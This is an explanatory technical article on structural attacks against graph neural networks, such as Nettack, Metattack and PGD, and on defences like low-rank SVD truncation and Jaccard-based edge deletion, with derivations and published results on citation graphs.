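# Low-rank approximation and similarity-based edge reweighting as defences for graph neural networks

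## How changing a few edges misleads a graph neural network

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for networks, such as papers that cite one another or accounts that follow one another. For each node, it computes a representation that combines the node's own features with those of its neighbours. Using the neighbours usually makes predictions more accurate, but it also means that anyone who can add or remove connections can change the predictions without touching the model. Low-rank approximation and similarity-based edge reweighting are two defences against such tampering. Both try to repair the graph, or at least weaken suspicious connections, so that an otherwise ordinary GNN can work with it.

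### Node classification and the GCN

Most research on these defences studies node classification, and the usual example is a citation network. Each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and every paper belongs to one subject class. The model receives the classes of a few papers and must predict the rest. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) gave their model the text features and citations of all the papers, but the labels of only 20 papers per class. The test papers are therefore in the graph during training with only their labels missing, a setting called transductive.

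The data consists of two tables of numbers. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row per node. In a citation network, where each node is a paper, the columns of X typically stand for words, and a 1 means the paper contains that word.

Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) is the standard simple GNN and the usual undefended baseline. It first links every node to itself, which gives the matrix Ã = A + I, where I is the identity matrix. It then scales each entry by the number of links at both ends:

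Âᵢⱼ = Ãᵢⱼ / √(d̃ᵢ d̃ⱼ)

Here d̃ᵢ is the number of links of node i, including the link to itself. One layer of the network computes

H⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ(Â H⁽ˡ⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾)

where H⁽ˡ⁾ holds the node representations at layer l (H⁽⁰⁾ is X), W⁽ˡ⁾ holds the weights that training adjusts, and σ is a simple non-linear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The common version has two layers:

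Z = softmax(Â ReLU(Â X W⁽⁰⁾) W⁽¹⁾)

The softmax function turns the final scores into probabilities, so each row of Z gives one node's probability for every class. The edges enter the formula only through Â. Because the formula multiplies by Â twice, each node's prediction depends on nodes up to two edges away.

### What one false neighbour does

A small example shows the effect. Suppose each node carries a single number, positive for class P and negative for class Q, and the network takes a plain average over a node and its neighbours. (The GCN does exactly this when all the nodes involved have the same degree, meaning the same number of neighbours.)

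Suppose a node has the value +1 and its two neighbours have +1 and −1. The average of the three values is 1/3, so the node goes to class P. If an attacker adds a false neighbour with the value −1, the average falls to 0, which is on the boundary between the classes. A second false neighbour with the same value moves the node into class Q.

A node of degree 20 starts from the same average if 14 of the 21 values are +1 and 7 are −1. Adding one false neighbour lowers the average from 0.33 to 0.27. The attacker needs to add seven to reach the boundary and eight to cross it.

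Because of the GCN's scaling, the weight of a false edge also depends on the node at its other end. If the target had two neighbours before the attack, adding one false edge raises its d̃ to 4. A false neighbour that previously had one link now has a d̃ of 3, so the new edge gets a weight of 1/√12, or about 0.29. If the false neighbour previously had 98 links, the weight is only 0.05. Other things being equal, a false neighbour with few links does more damage than one with many.

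Experiments on real graphs confirm that a single change can be enough to mislead a GNN. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, attacked nodes that a GCN had classified correctly and allowed one change per target. On the Cora citation network, the GCN then misclassified between 13 and 32% of the targets, depending on the attack. The lowest rate came from a deliberately naive method that picks edges by degree and features, while the more elaborate attacks all reached at least 26%. These rates also depend on which nodes are targeted. Ngo and colleagues included the ten correctly classified nodes of highest degree in every run, and they argue that earlier studies made attacks look stronger than they are because they often under-represented such nodes.

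### Kinds of attack

A structural attack changes edges but not features. Its budget, usually written Δ, is the largest number of edges the attacker may add or remove. Each edge appears twice in a symmetric adjacency matrix, so the attacked matrix may differ from the original in at most 2Δ entries. Researchers express the budget as a share of all edges when the attack targets the whole graph, and relative to the node's degree when it targets one node.

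Some papers also require the changes to be hard to notice. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) accepted a change only if a strict statistical test found almost no difference between the degree distributions before and after it. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) omitted this condition, partly because earlier work had found that it barely weakens an attack.

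In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph on which an already trained model makes predictions, whereas in a poisoning attack the attacker changes the graph before the model trains on it. Poisoning is harder for the attacker, who has to choose edges by how they will affect what the model learns. Zügner and colleagues point out that poisoning is also the more natural threat in a transductive setting, because the test nodes are already part of the training graph.

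Attacks also differ in their aim. A targeted attack tries to get one chosen node misclassified. It is direct if the attacker changes the target's own edges, and an influence attack if the attacker changes only the edges of other nearby nodes, which can work because information travels two links. A global attack tries to lower accuracy over the whole test set. Mujkanovic and colleagues call targeted attacks "local", and other papers call global attacks "non-targeted".

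The most important factor in judging a defence is how much the attacker knows about it. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the changes on another model, usually an undefended GCN, and applies them to the defended one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker takes the defence into account from the start. Nearly all the early evidence for graph cleaning comes from transfer attacks, and several of the same defences later performed much worse against adaptive attacks.

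### What Nettack, Metattack and PGD search for

Nettack, a targeted attack by Zügner and colleagues, uses a simplified GCN without the ReLU step, which reduces the model to softmax(Â²XW). For each permitted change, it computes how much the score of the highest-scoring wrong class would rise relative to the score of the current class. It makes the most effective change and repeats until the budget runs out. Nettack can also alter features, but Zügner and colleagues found edge changes more effective.

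Direct attacks with a budget of the target's degree plus two reduced a GCN's accuracy on the targets from 90% to 1% on the Cora-ML citation network, when the model was retrained on the attacked graph. Accuracy was 61% after adding random edges to nodes of other classes and 67% after influence attacks. High degree gave targets little protection because the budget grew with it. Accuracy after direct attacks was 0.3% for targets with one to five neighbours and 5% for targets with more than a hundred.

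*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, a global poisoning attack. It treats the graph as a hyperparameter, a setting fixed before training begins. The attacker trains a substitute model and differentiates through all its training steps to estimate how each possible edge change would affect the error after training. The attacker flips the edge with the largest estimated effect, then trains again. The attacker does not have the test labels, so the strongest version uses the substitute model's guesses instead. In tests on citation networks, changing 5% of the edges raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML and from 28.5% to 34.6% on Citeseer. The error on Citeseer was then higher than that of a simple classifier that ignored the citations.

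In a further test on Cora-ML, Zügner and Günnemann changed a quarter of the edges, trained a network on each version of the graph, and tested each set of weights on the other version. Weights from the clean graph still gave 83% accuracy on the poisoned graph, close to their 85% on the clean one. Weights from the poisoned graph gave only about 50% even on the clean graph. The attack did most of its harm through the trained weights, so a defence against it has to act before or during training.

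Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an older optimisation method that Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) adapted to edges in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*. Gradient methods need to take small steps, but an edge is either present or absent. The attack therefore gives every pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1, which works like a probability of adding or removing the edge between them. Each round changes these numbers to strengthen the attack, then projects them back to allowed values by clipping them to the range from 0 to 1. If the clipped numbers would sum to more than the budget, the same amount is subtracted from all of them before clipping. At the end, the attacker uses these probabilities to draw several random sets of edge changes and keeps the most damaging set that respects the budget.

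Unlike Nettack and Metattack, which fix one edge change at a time, PGD can revise early choices. However, it has to consider every pair of nodes. A graph with N nodes has N(N−1)/2 pairs, which is about 3.9 million for Cora-ML and 194 million for Pubmed, a citation network with 19,717 papers.

### Two traces that attacks leave

The defences grew out of two observations about early attacks. The first is that these attacks mostly added edges, and mostly between dissimilar nodes. About 81% of Metattack's changes to Cora-ML were additions, and 71% of all its changes were additions between nodes of different classes. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in several targeted attacks, which connected the target to nodes that shared few or no features with it.

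Such edges stand out because citation networks are homophilous, meaning that linked nodes tend to share a class or features. The opposite tendency is called heterophily. Mujkanovic and colleagues measured homophily as the share of edges that join nodes of the same class, and found 80% for their version of Cora-ML and 74% for Citeseer. The other 20% and 26% of genuine edges join different classes, so a mismatch makes an edge suspicious but doesn't prove that an attacker added it.

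A mismatch in labels does not fully explain why an edge does harm. Zügner and Günnemann compared Metattack with a simple method that knows every true label, removes edges at random within classes and adds them at random between classes. With the same 5% budget, the simple method raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML to 18.0%, while Metattack raised it to 24.5%.

The other observation concerns the adjacency matrix as a whole. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each weighted by a singular value. Patterns with large singular values carry the broad structure of the graph. In *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues reasoned that Nettack should affect the small singular values because it touches few nodes. Their plots of the matrix before and after an attack supported this.

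Both observations describe attacks designed against undefended models. The searches behind those attacks did not penalise or limit links between dissimilar nodes or changes in the small singular values. An attacker who knows the filter can restrict the search to edges that pass it.

### The standard graphs

Three small graphs appear in much of this literature. Cora-ML and Citeseer are citation networks. PoliticalBlogs, often called PolBlogs, links American political blogs from around the 2004 election, divided into two camps. The sizes below come from Zügner and Günnemann's paper, which kept only the largest connected part of each graph. The average degree is calculated from these sizes.

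| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 2,879 | 7 | 5.7 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3,703 | 6 | 3.6 |
| PoliticalBlogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | none | 2 | 27.4 |

PoliticalBlogs has no node features, so methods that compare the features of linked nodes have nothing to work with. It is also much denser than the citation networks, where a typical node has so few neighbours that one false edge has a large effect.

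A dataset's name does not reliably identify the graph a paper used. The graph that Mujkanovic and colleagues call "Cora ML" has 2,485 nodes, 5,069 edges and 1,433 features. Its feature count matches that of Kipf and Welling's Cora, which has 2,708 nodes, rather than that of the Cora-ML in the table. Accuracies from different papers may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to any attack or defence.

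### Cleaning once or reweighting in every layer

GCN-SVD and GCN-Jaccard clean the graph once, before an ordinary GCN trains on it. GCN-SVD, from Entezari and colleagues, replaces the adjacency matrix with a rank-r approximation, built from only the original matrix's r largest singular values and their vectors. GCN-Jaccard, from Wu and colleagues, deletes edges whose endpoints share too few features.

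GNNGuard (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) works inside the network. Before every layer, it compares the current representations of linked nodes and recomputes each edge's weight, reducing some weights and setting others to zero. In the first layer it compares the original features, much as GCN-Jaccard does. In the second it compares learned representations, so an edge's weight can change between layers and during training.

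GCN-Jaccard cleans the graph before training, so the result is easy to inspect, and the graph's owner can list the deleted edges or use the cleaned graph with another model. But if it deletes a genuine edge, that edge stays deleted, whatever the network later learns about its endpoints. GNNGuard can revise its edge weights as the network learns, but it has to repeat its comparison of endpoints throughout training, and it leaves no single cleaned graph to examine.

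Mujkanovic and colleagues classify GCN-SVD and GCN-Jaccard as methods that improve the graph, and GNNGuard as one that improves the architecture. Most discussions still group the three together because they all keep the basic GCN design and change the matrix that mixes the neighbours' features. Each also relies on some property that should distinguish genuine edges from false ones. For GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard, that property is similarity between the endpoints. Zhang and Zitnik compared GNNGuard with both earlier methods, which they called GNN-SVD and GNN-Jaccard.

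## Rebuilding the graph from its largest singular values

Nettack mostly disturbs the small singular values, so GCN-SVD discards them and trains on the graph rebuilt from the rest. Entezari and colleagues called this "vaccinating" the network, a term they took from work on images, where JPEG compression removes the fine noise an attacker has added.

### The procedure

The defender does not need to know whether anyone has attacked the graph. The steps are the same either way:

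1. Compute the r largest singular values of A, σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, with their left and right singular vectors uᵢ and vᵢ.
2. Add up the r patterns to get the rank-r approximation Aᵣ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.
3. Do the same with the feature matrix X, because Nettack can change features too.
4. Train a GCN on the two rebuilt matrices and use its predictions.

Not every implementation includes step 3. *DeepRobust* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020), the manual for a software library of attacks and defences, describes GCN-SVD as truncating only the adjacency matrix. Results from the library may therefore come from a method slightly different from the original.

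Leaving out step 3 is the right choice for a graph without features. Researchers usually give such a graph the identity matrix as X, and its singular values all equal 1. Vu, Chunikhina and Raich (2020) point out in *Perturbation expansions and error bounds for the truncated singular value decomposition* that a truncation has a unique result only if σᵣ is larger than σᵣ₊₁ or equal to zero. Truncating an identity matrix would therefore keep r arbitrary directions and discard the rest.

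The method uses singular values because, by the Eckart–Young theorem, no matrix of rank r or less is closer to A than Aᵣ. Distance here is the Frobenius norm of the difference between two matrices, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The squared distance between A and Aᵣ is σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …, the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. However, if an attacker has changed the graph, Aᵣ is the best rank-r approximation of the attacked matrix, and the theorem does not bound its distance from the clean one.

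For an undirected graph, A is symmetric, and its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. A symmetric matrix can be written as λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂u₂ᵀ + …, with real eigenvalues λᵢ and perpendicular eigenvectors uᵢ. When λᵢ is negative, the singular value decomposition uses |λᵢ| and moves the minus sign into one of the two vectors. GCN-SVD therefore keeps the eigenvalues furthest from zero, including large negative ones. A star, meaning one hub linked to n otherwise unconnected nodes, has the eigenvalues √n and −√n. A hub in a real graph can likewise produce both a positive and a negative eigenvalue among those furthest from zero.

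### The rule for choosing r

Entezari and colleagues derived their rule from the structure of a direct attack. Suppose δA is the attacked adjacency matrix minus the clean one. If the attacker changes n edges at a single target, δA has n entries of 1 or −1 in the target's row, the same entries in its column, and zeros elsewhere. Apart from the signs, δA is the adjacency matrix of a star graph. The only nonzero eigenvalue of δA² is n, which occurs twice, so the largest singular value of δA is √n.

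Nettack's budget in these tests was the target's degree d plus two, so n = d + 2. Entezari and colleagues argued that truncation removes the attack if

σᵣ > √(d + 2), or equivalently d < σᵣ² − 2

For a target with seven neighbours, n is 9, so the rule requires σᵣ to be above 3. Since σᵣ gets smaller as r grows, the rule sets an upper limit on r. It sets no lower limit because it does not account for how much genuine structure the truncation discards.

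A graph has one r but many possible targets, so Entezari and colleagues asked that only a small share of nodes should have a degree of σᵣ² or more. They estimated this share by assuming that degrees follow a power law, in which the probability of degree d is proportional to d^(−α):

Pr(degree ≥ d) ≈ [ζ(α, d) − ζ(α, d_max + 1)] / [ζ(α, d_min) − ζ(α, d_max + 1)]

Here ζ(α, x) is the Hurwitz zeta function, the sum of (k + x)^(−α) over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The exponent α comes from the observed degrees, and d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest degrees considered. Anyone applying the rule to a particular graph can count the nodes above the limit instead of using the power law.

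At r = 10 the estimated share was 0.0013 on Citeseer (about three of 2,110 nodes), 0.0019 on Cora-ML (about five nodes) and 0.0037 on PoliticalBlogs (also about five). By this reasoning, a rank-10 approximation should protect almost every node.

### Testing the rule on two groups of four nodes

The singular values of the attacked matrix A + δA are those of A and δA combined in one list only when the patterns in the two matrices are perpendicular to each other. The rule of keeping only values above √n relies on this to remove everything that came from δA, but a false edge usually overlaps with the patterns that the defender keeps.

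For example, a graph might have eight nodes in two groups of four. Every node is linked to itself and to all members of its own group, so the adjacency matrix A consists of two 4 × 4 blocks of ones with zeros elsewhere. A has two singular values of 4 and six of 0, so a rank-2 approximation reproduces it exactly. An attacker then adds one false edge between a target node in the first group and a node in the second.

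The false edge on its own has a largest singular value of √1 = 1. The attacked matrix has the singular values 4.30, 3.79, 0.79 and 0.70, followed by zeros. With r = 2, σᵣ is 3.79, well above 1, so the rule predicts that truncation will remove the edge. The rebuilt matrix has these entries for the 16 pairs that cross between the groups:

| Pairs across the groups | Number of pairs | Before truncation | After truncation to rank 2 |
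|---|---|---|---|
| The two ends of the false edge | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| One end of the false edge and another node | 6 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Two other nodes | 9 | 0 | −0.065 |

The false entry keeps almost half its weight, and the truncation has created weak links between pairs that had none. The target is now linked to all four members of the other group, with weights of 0.45, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18. These add up to about 1.00, the weight of the original false edge. The share of the weight in the target's row that leads to the wrong group has therefore barely changed, from 20% to 19.5%. If the members of each group have similar features, a network that averages over neighbours would hardly benefit from the truncation.

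Other ranks do no better. At rank 1, the entry for two ordinary nodes is 0.46 whether or not they belong to the same group, so the rebuilt matrix no longer distinguishes the groups. At rank 3, the false entry is back up to 0.78, and at rank 4 the truncation reproduces the attacked matrix exactly.

### How much of a false edge survives

A general formula comes from the work of Vu and colleagues on how truncation responds to small changes. Suppose that A has exactly rank r, and let P be the matrix that projects onto the kept components, P = u₁u₁ᵀ + … + uᵣuᵣᵀ. For a symmetric matrix and a symmetric change Δ, their result reads

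(A + Δ)ᵣ ≈ A + Δ − (I − P)Δ(I − P)

The approximation omits terms of second or higher order in Δ. Truncation removes only the part of the change that lies outside the kept components on both the row side and the column side. The singular values do not appear in the formula and affect only its accuracy, which Vu and colleagues establish for changes whose largest singular value is below σᵣ/2.

A false edge between nodes i and j is a Δ with a 1 in positions (i, j) and (j, i). Entry (i, j) of the removed part works out as (1 − Pᵢᵢ)(1 − Pⱼⱼ) + Pᵢⱼ². If the nodes belong to separate groups, as in the example, Pᵢⱼ is zero, and the share of the false entry that survives is

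1 − (1 − Pᵢᵢ)(1 − Pⱼⱼ)

The value Pᵢᵢ measures how much node i contributes to the kept components. With two groups of m nodes each, every node has Pᵢᵢ = 1/m, so the surviving share is 1 − (1 − 1/m)² = 2/m − 1/m². For m = 4 this gives 0.44, close to the exact 0.45. For larger groups the share is about 2/m, so with 100 nodes per group about 2% of the false entry remains.

This protects the target less than it appears to, because truncation replaces one strong false link with many weak ones. To first order, the target also gets an entry of (1 − 1/m)/m for each of the other m − 1 nodes in the wrong group, and its total weight towards that group stays at exactly 1 for every m. Truncation helps to the extent that the attacker had picked an unusually harmful neighbour, since the target now receives something closer to the group's average features.

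In real graphs, unlike the example, some nodes contribute far more than others to the kept components. The values Pᵢᵢ sum to r over the whole graph, so on Citeseer with r = 10 they average 0.005. Mujkanovic and colleagues observed that the leading eigenvectors of A usually have only a few large entries, so a few nodes account for much of this total and most nodes for very little. If the formula applied, a false edge between two average nodes would keep about 1% of its weight, while one between an average node and a node with Pⱼⱼ = 0.5 would keep about half.

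A node with a very small Pᵢᵢ also loses its genuine edges, because the length of its row in Aᵣ cannot exceed σ₁√Pᵢᵢ. The GCN then adds a self-loop, which outweighs the node's other edges. It therefore classifies the node mainly from the node's own features, which an attack on edges cannot change. This may explain much of the protection that GCN-SVD gives in practice, and some of the accuracy it loses on clean graphs.

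The other difference is that a real adjacency matrix does not have rank 10. The full formula of Vu and colleagues then includes further terms, with factors such as σⱼ²/(σᵢ² − σⱼ²) for each kept singular value σᵢ and discarded singular value σⱼ. These factors become large when the last kept value is close to the first discarded one. If σ₁₀ = 6 and σ₁₁ = 5.9, the factor is about 29. The formula also requires the largest singular value of the change to be less than half the gap between σᵣ and σᵣ₊₁. Even a single false edge has a singular value of 1, so the gap would have to be larger than 2. A graph whose singular values decline gradually has no such gap, and the surviving share is then only a rough guide. Adding some test edges, truncating, and looking at the rebuilt rows is a safer way to find out what the method does on a particular graph.

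### Results against Nettack

Entezari and colleagues tested the defence on the three graphs that Zügner and colleagues had used for Nettack. They took a random 20% of the nodes as labelled data, half for training and half for validation, and ran the experiment on five such splits. In each split they attacked 40 nodes: the ten that the GCN classified correctly with the largest margin, the ten with the smallest margin, and 20 random ones. The attacks were direct, changed both edges and features, and took place before training.

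Among the tested ranks of 5, 10, 15 and 50, r = 10 worked best on all three graphs. The table gives the share of target nodes that each model classified correctly at that rank.

| | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PoliticalBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, clean graph | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| GCN, after Nettack | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| GCN-SVD, clean graph | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| GCN-SVD, after Nettack | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

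With 200 attacked nodes per graph, the margin of error on each figure is several percentage points. The improvement under attack is far too large to be chance, but the three-point loss on the clean Citeseer graph could be. The six-point losses on the other two graphs are harder to attribute to chance, and other researchers later found larger losses.

Nettack lowered the accuracy of GCN-SVD by 16 points on Citeseer, 17 on Cora-ML and 22 on PoliticalBlogs, compared with the clean graphs, even though rank 10 should leave fewer than 0.4% of nodes exposed under the rank rule. Some of this loss may come from the feature changes, which the rule does not cover because it applies only to edges.

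Mujkanovic and colleagues note that Nettack spends much of its budget against GCN-SVD on edges that the truncation filters out. The defence did much worse against LowBlow, Entezari and colleagues' own attack on the large singular values, and it collapsed under Mujkanovic and colleagues' adaptive attacks.

*Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chang, Rong and colleagues, 2021) compared GCN-SVD with other defences on five graphs. Two of these were not citation networks. Coauthor CS links researchers who have written papers together, and Amazon Photo links products that customers buy together. The Nettack columns below show accuracy on targets that the GCN classified correctly before the attack, with one edge change per target. The Metattack columns show accuracy on the whole test set.

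| Graph | Nettack, GCN | Nettack, GCN-SVD | Metattack, GCN | Metattack, GCN-SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.350 | 0.700 | 0.701 | 0.717 |
| Citeseer | 0.425 | 0.825 | 0.657 | 0.664 |
| Pubmed | 0.450 | 0.600 | 0.807 | 0.823 |
| Coauthor CS | 0.650 | 0.725 | 0.836 | 0.852 |
| Amazon Photo | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.854 | 0.862 |

Against Nettack, GCN-SVD doubled the accuracy on Cora and nearly doubled it on Citeseer, where it beat all the other defences in the comparison. Against Metattack, it gained less than two points on every graph. There is no reason to expect more from the rank rule, which is based on a few changes at one node, whereas Metattack spreads its changes over the graph. Truncation also lowers accuracy on the nodes that the attack did not affect, which reduces the net gain against a global attack.

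### The cost on clean graphs

That loss of accuracy varies greatly between graphs. In *DefenseVGAE*, Zhang and Ma (2020) trained GCN-SVD on three unattacked graphs and measured accuracy over the whole test set. Accuracy fell from 80.4% to 64.2% on Cora and from 68.1% to 59.4% on Citeseer, but only from 95.7% to 93.9% on PoliticalBlogs. They considered the losses on the two citation networks so severe that they left GCN-SVD out of their attack experiments there. *GUARD* (2022), which proposes a different defence, also reports a significant drop in clean accuracy from truncation, larger than the drop from deleting dissimilar edges with GCN-Jaccard.

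Zhang and Ma's figure for Cora is much worse than the six-point drop that Entezari and colleagues reported on Cora-ML. The two experiments used different versions of the graph and different training nodes. Entezari and colleagues also measured accuracy only on their 40 targets per split, choosing a quarter of them because the GCN was especially confident about them. Accuracy over the whole test set is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use the method.

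On PoliticalBlogs, after Nettack had made five edge changes per target, GCN-SVD classified 79.6% of Zhang and Ma's targets correctly, compared with 59.4% for the undefended GCN. After Metattack had changed 5% of the edges, its accuracy was 93.5%, against 77.2% for the GCN. The defence probably did well because the graph consists mainly of two political camps with dense links inside each, a pattern that a few components can describe. Citation networks are sparse and contain many small clusters of papers, too many for ten components to represent.

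Raising r restores the lost structure. In *GARNET*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) varied r on Cora and found that clean accuracy rose considerably as the truncation kept more components. They argue that a typical rank of 50 is far below the rank of the clean graph and discards structure that the network needs. They add that this loss also hurts accuracy under attack, because an attacked graph still consists mostly of genuine edges. But a larger r also lets more of the attack through, as the two-group example shows at ranks 3 and 4. The best r therefore depends on both the graph and the strength of the attack, and a defender cannot observe the attack's strength in advance. It is sensible to compare several ranks and an undefended GCN on validation nodes, and to treat the rank rule only as a rough upper limit.

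### Which components stay stable under attack

The justification for GCN-SVD assumes that an attack does not affect the large components. Chang and colleagues call this inaccurate. They studied the normalised adjacency matrix, scaled by degree as in the GCN but without self-loops. Its eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue near 1 changes little from a node to its neighbours, so they call the components with positive eigenvalues low-frequency. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue near −1 tends to switch sign across edges, so they call the components with negative eigenvalues high-frequency.

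Suppose an attacker adds an edge between nodes p and q. According to Chang and colleagues, an eigenvalue λ with eigenvector u then changes by

Δλ = 2uₚu_q − λ(uₚ² + u_q²)

Deleting an edge has the opposite effect. The right-hand side is close to −(uₚ − u_q)² when λ is close to 1, and close to (uₚ + u_q)² when λ is close to −1. A low-frequency eigenvalue therefore changes little when its eigenvector has similar values at both ends of the new edge. It changes a lot when the values differ widely, and can then change more than a high-frequency eigenvalue.

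Low-frequency eigenvectors often separate communities, with positive values in one and negative values in another. A false edge between two communities joins nodes with very different values, and attackers tend to add edges between nodes of different classes. The most harmful changes can therefore disturb the components that GCN-SVD relies on.

Chang and colleagues then derived a "robust interval", a range of positive eigenvalues that always move less than any negative eigenvalue when one edge changes. On average across their five graphs, only about 40% of the eigenvalues in the lowest quarter of frequencies fell inside it.

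Their proofs assume that the eigenvectors form a complete set of perpendicular vectors without negative entries. Two such vectors can be perpendicular only if no node has a nonzero value in both, so each vector in a complete set must be nonzero at only one node. No graph with an edge between two different nodes strictly meets this condition. Standard perturbation theory gives the same formula for Δλ without the assumption, as a first-order estimate, provided that the eigenvectors are scaled by node degree. The formula therefore still supports the warning about edges between communities, but the exact limits of the robust interval are less well supported.

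The result also concerns eigenvalues of the normalised matrix, whereas GCN-SVD truncates A itself and relies on both its singular values and singular vectors being stable. Weyl's inequality, which Vu and colleagues cite, limits the change in any singular value to the largest singular value of the change to the matrix, which is √n for n false edges at one node. But when two singular values are close together, even a small change to the matrix can rotate their vectors substantially. The Davis–Kahan theorem bounds the rotation of a group of vectors by the size of the change divided by the gap between the group's singular values and the remaining ones.

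Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, exploited this sensitivity to attack OpenGraph, a pretrained model that represents any graph through its leading singular vectors. They used perturbation theory to choose edge changes that would rotate those vectors. Changing a tenth of the edges reduced OpenGraph's accuracy by 15% of its original value, about five times the effect of random changes. OpenGraph is a different kind of model from GCN-SVD, but the attack shows that an attacker can deliberately shift a graph's leading singular vectors.

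### The dense matrix and its memory cost

An adjacency matrix is mostly zeros, and software saves memory by storing only the nonzero entries. The rebuilt matrix Aᵣ has a nonzero number in almost every position, as if every node were linked to every other. Some of these weights are negative. The GCN divides by the square root of each row's sum, which may not be positive, so an implementation should check it.

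At four bytes per number, a dense matrix takes 18 megabytes for the 2,110 nodes of Citeseer and 1.6 gigabytes for the 19,717 nodes of Pubmed. For ogbn-arXiv, a citation network with 169,343 papers, it takes 115 gigabytes. The computation needs additional memory. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) puts the memory needed for an attack that uses Pubmed's dense matrix at around 20 gigabytes, more than ten times the size of the matrix.

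*Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports that GCN-SVD used about 6,000 and 8,000 mebibytes of graphics memory on two smaller datasets, took about 20 minutes on each, and exceeded the available 32 gibibytes on ogbn-arXiv. Deng and colleagues report that earlier defences ran out of memory on a graph of only 20,000 nodes, and they designed GARNET to produce a sparse graph instead.

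Computing the decomposition is a smaller obstacle, because GCN-SVD needs only the r largest components. Chang and colleagues point out that the Lanczos algorithm, an iterative method, finds the leading eigenvectors of a sparse matrix in time proportional to crN, where N is the number of nodes and c is the average number of nonzero entries per row. *GUARD* gives a running time proportional to N³, which is right for a full decomposition.

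The GCN can also run without building the dense matrix, because it uses Aᵣ only to multiply other matrices. The product AᵣH can be computed by multiplying H first by Vᵣᵀ, then by the diagonal matrix of the r singular values, and then by Uᵣ, where the columns of Uᵣ and Vᵣ are the kept singular vectors. The row sums come from the same calculation with a column of ones in place of H, and the links from each node to itself can be added separately. For ogbn-arXiv at r = 10, the two sets of vectors take about 14 megabytes. This makes the method practical on large graphs, but a rank of 10 probably discards even more of their structure than it does of Cora's.

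## Deleting edges between nodes with little in common

GCN-Jaccard checks edges individually and deletes those whose endpoints share too few features, whereas GCN-SVD looks for damage in the overall pattern of edges. GCN-Jaccard leaves the remaining edges unchanged, so the adjacency matrix stays sparse.

### From learned weights to a fixed rule

Wu and colleagues began with a different defence. They reasoned that attacks on a GCN succeed because the defender trains directly on the attacked graph. If training also adjusted the edge weights, the graph might move away from the one the attacker had prepared.

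Wu and colleagues tried this on a single node of Cora-ML, which a GCN had classified correctly with very high confidence. After Nettack had changed the graph, an ordinary GCN put the node in the wrong class with a confidence of 0.998. They then trained a GCN with the same loss function and other settings, but let the edge weights change during training from their values in the attacked graph. This model classified the node correctly with a confidence of 0.912.

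To find out why, they compared the learned weight of each of the node's edges with the similarity of its endpoints. In the clean graph, the node shared at least one feature with every neighbour, so all its edges with a similarity of zero came from the attack. Training had given most of these edges low weights.

Evidence from one node is weak, but it suggested a simpler defence. If training mainly lowers the weights of edges between dissimilar nodes, a defender can measure similarity directly and delete those edges before training. This avoids learnable edge weights, which add parameters and may make the model slower and less accurate.

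### The Jaccard similarity

The Jaccard similarity of two nodes u and v with binary features is

Jᵤᵥ = M₁₁ / (M₁₀ + M₀₁ + M₁₁)

Here M₁₁ is the number of features that both nodes have, M₁₀ the number that only u has, and M₀₁ the number that only v has. The result is 1 if the two nodes have exactly the same features and 0 if they have none in common.

Suppose the vocabulary has eight words, and two papers have the feature vectors

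u = (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0)
v = (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0)

Both papers contain the first and fourth words, so M₁₁ = 2. Only u contains the second and seventh, so M₁₀ = 2, and only v contains the fifth, so M₀₁ = 1. The similarity is 2/5 = 0.4. The three words that neither paper contains do not count, because each paper uses only a small part of the vocabulary and counting shared absences would make almost any two papers look alike.

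The defence then has three steps:

1. Compute the similarity of the endpoints of every existing edge.
2. Delete each edge whose similarity is at or below a threshold ε.
3. Train an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph.

Wu and colleagues set ε to 0 in their tests, which deletes only edges between nodes that have nothing in common. At this setting, the rule must delete edges with similarity at or below the threshold, which is also how Mujkanovic and colleagues define it. A program that deletes only edges strictly below the threshold would delete nothing.

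Wu and colleagues illustrate the attack with node 200 of Cora-ML, which had three neighbours. Nettack deleted the edge between nodes 200 and 1582 and added edges from node 200 to nodes 1762 and 350. The similarity between nodes 200 and 1582 was 0.113, meaning that about one in nine of the words found in either paper appeared in both. Node 200 had no words in common with either new neighbour.

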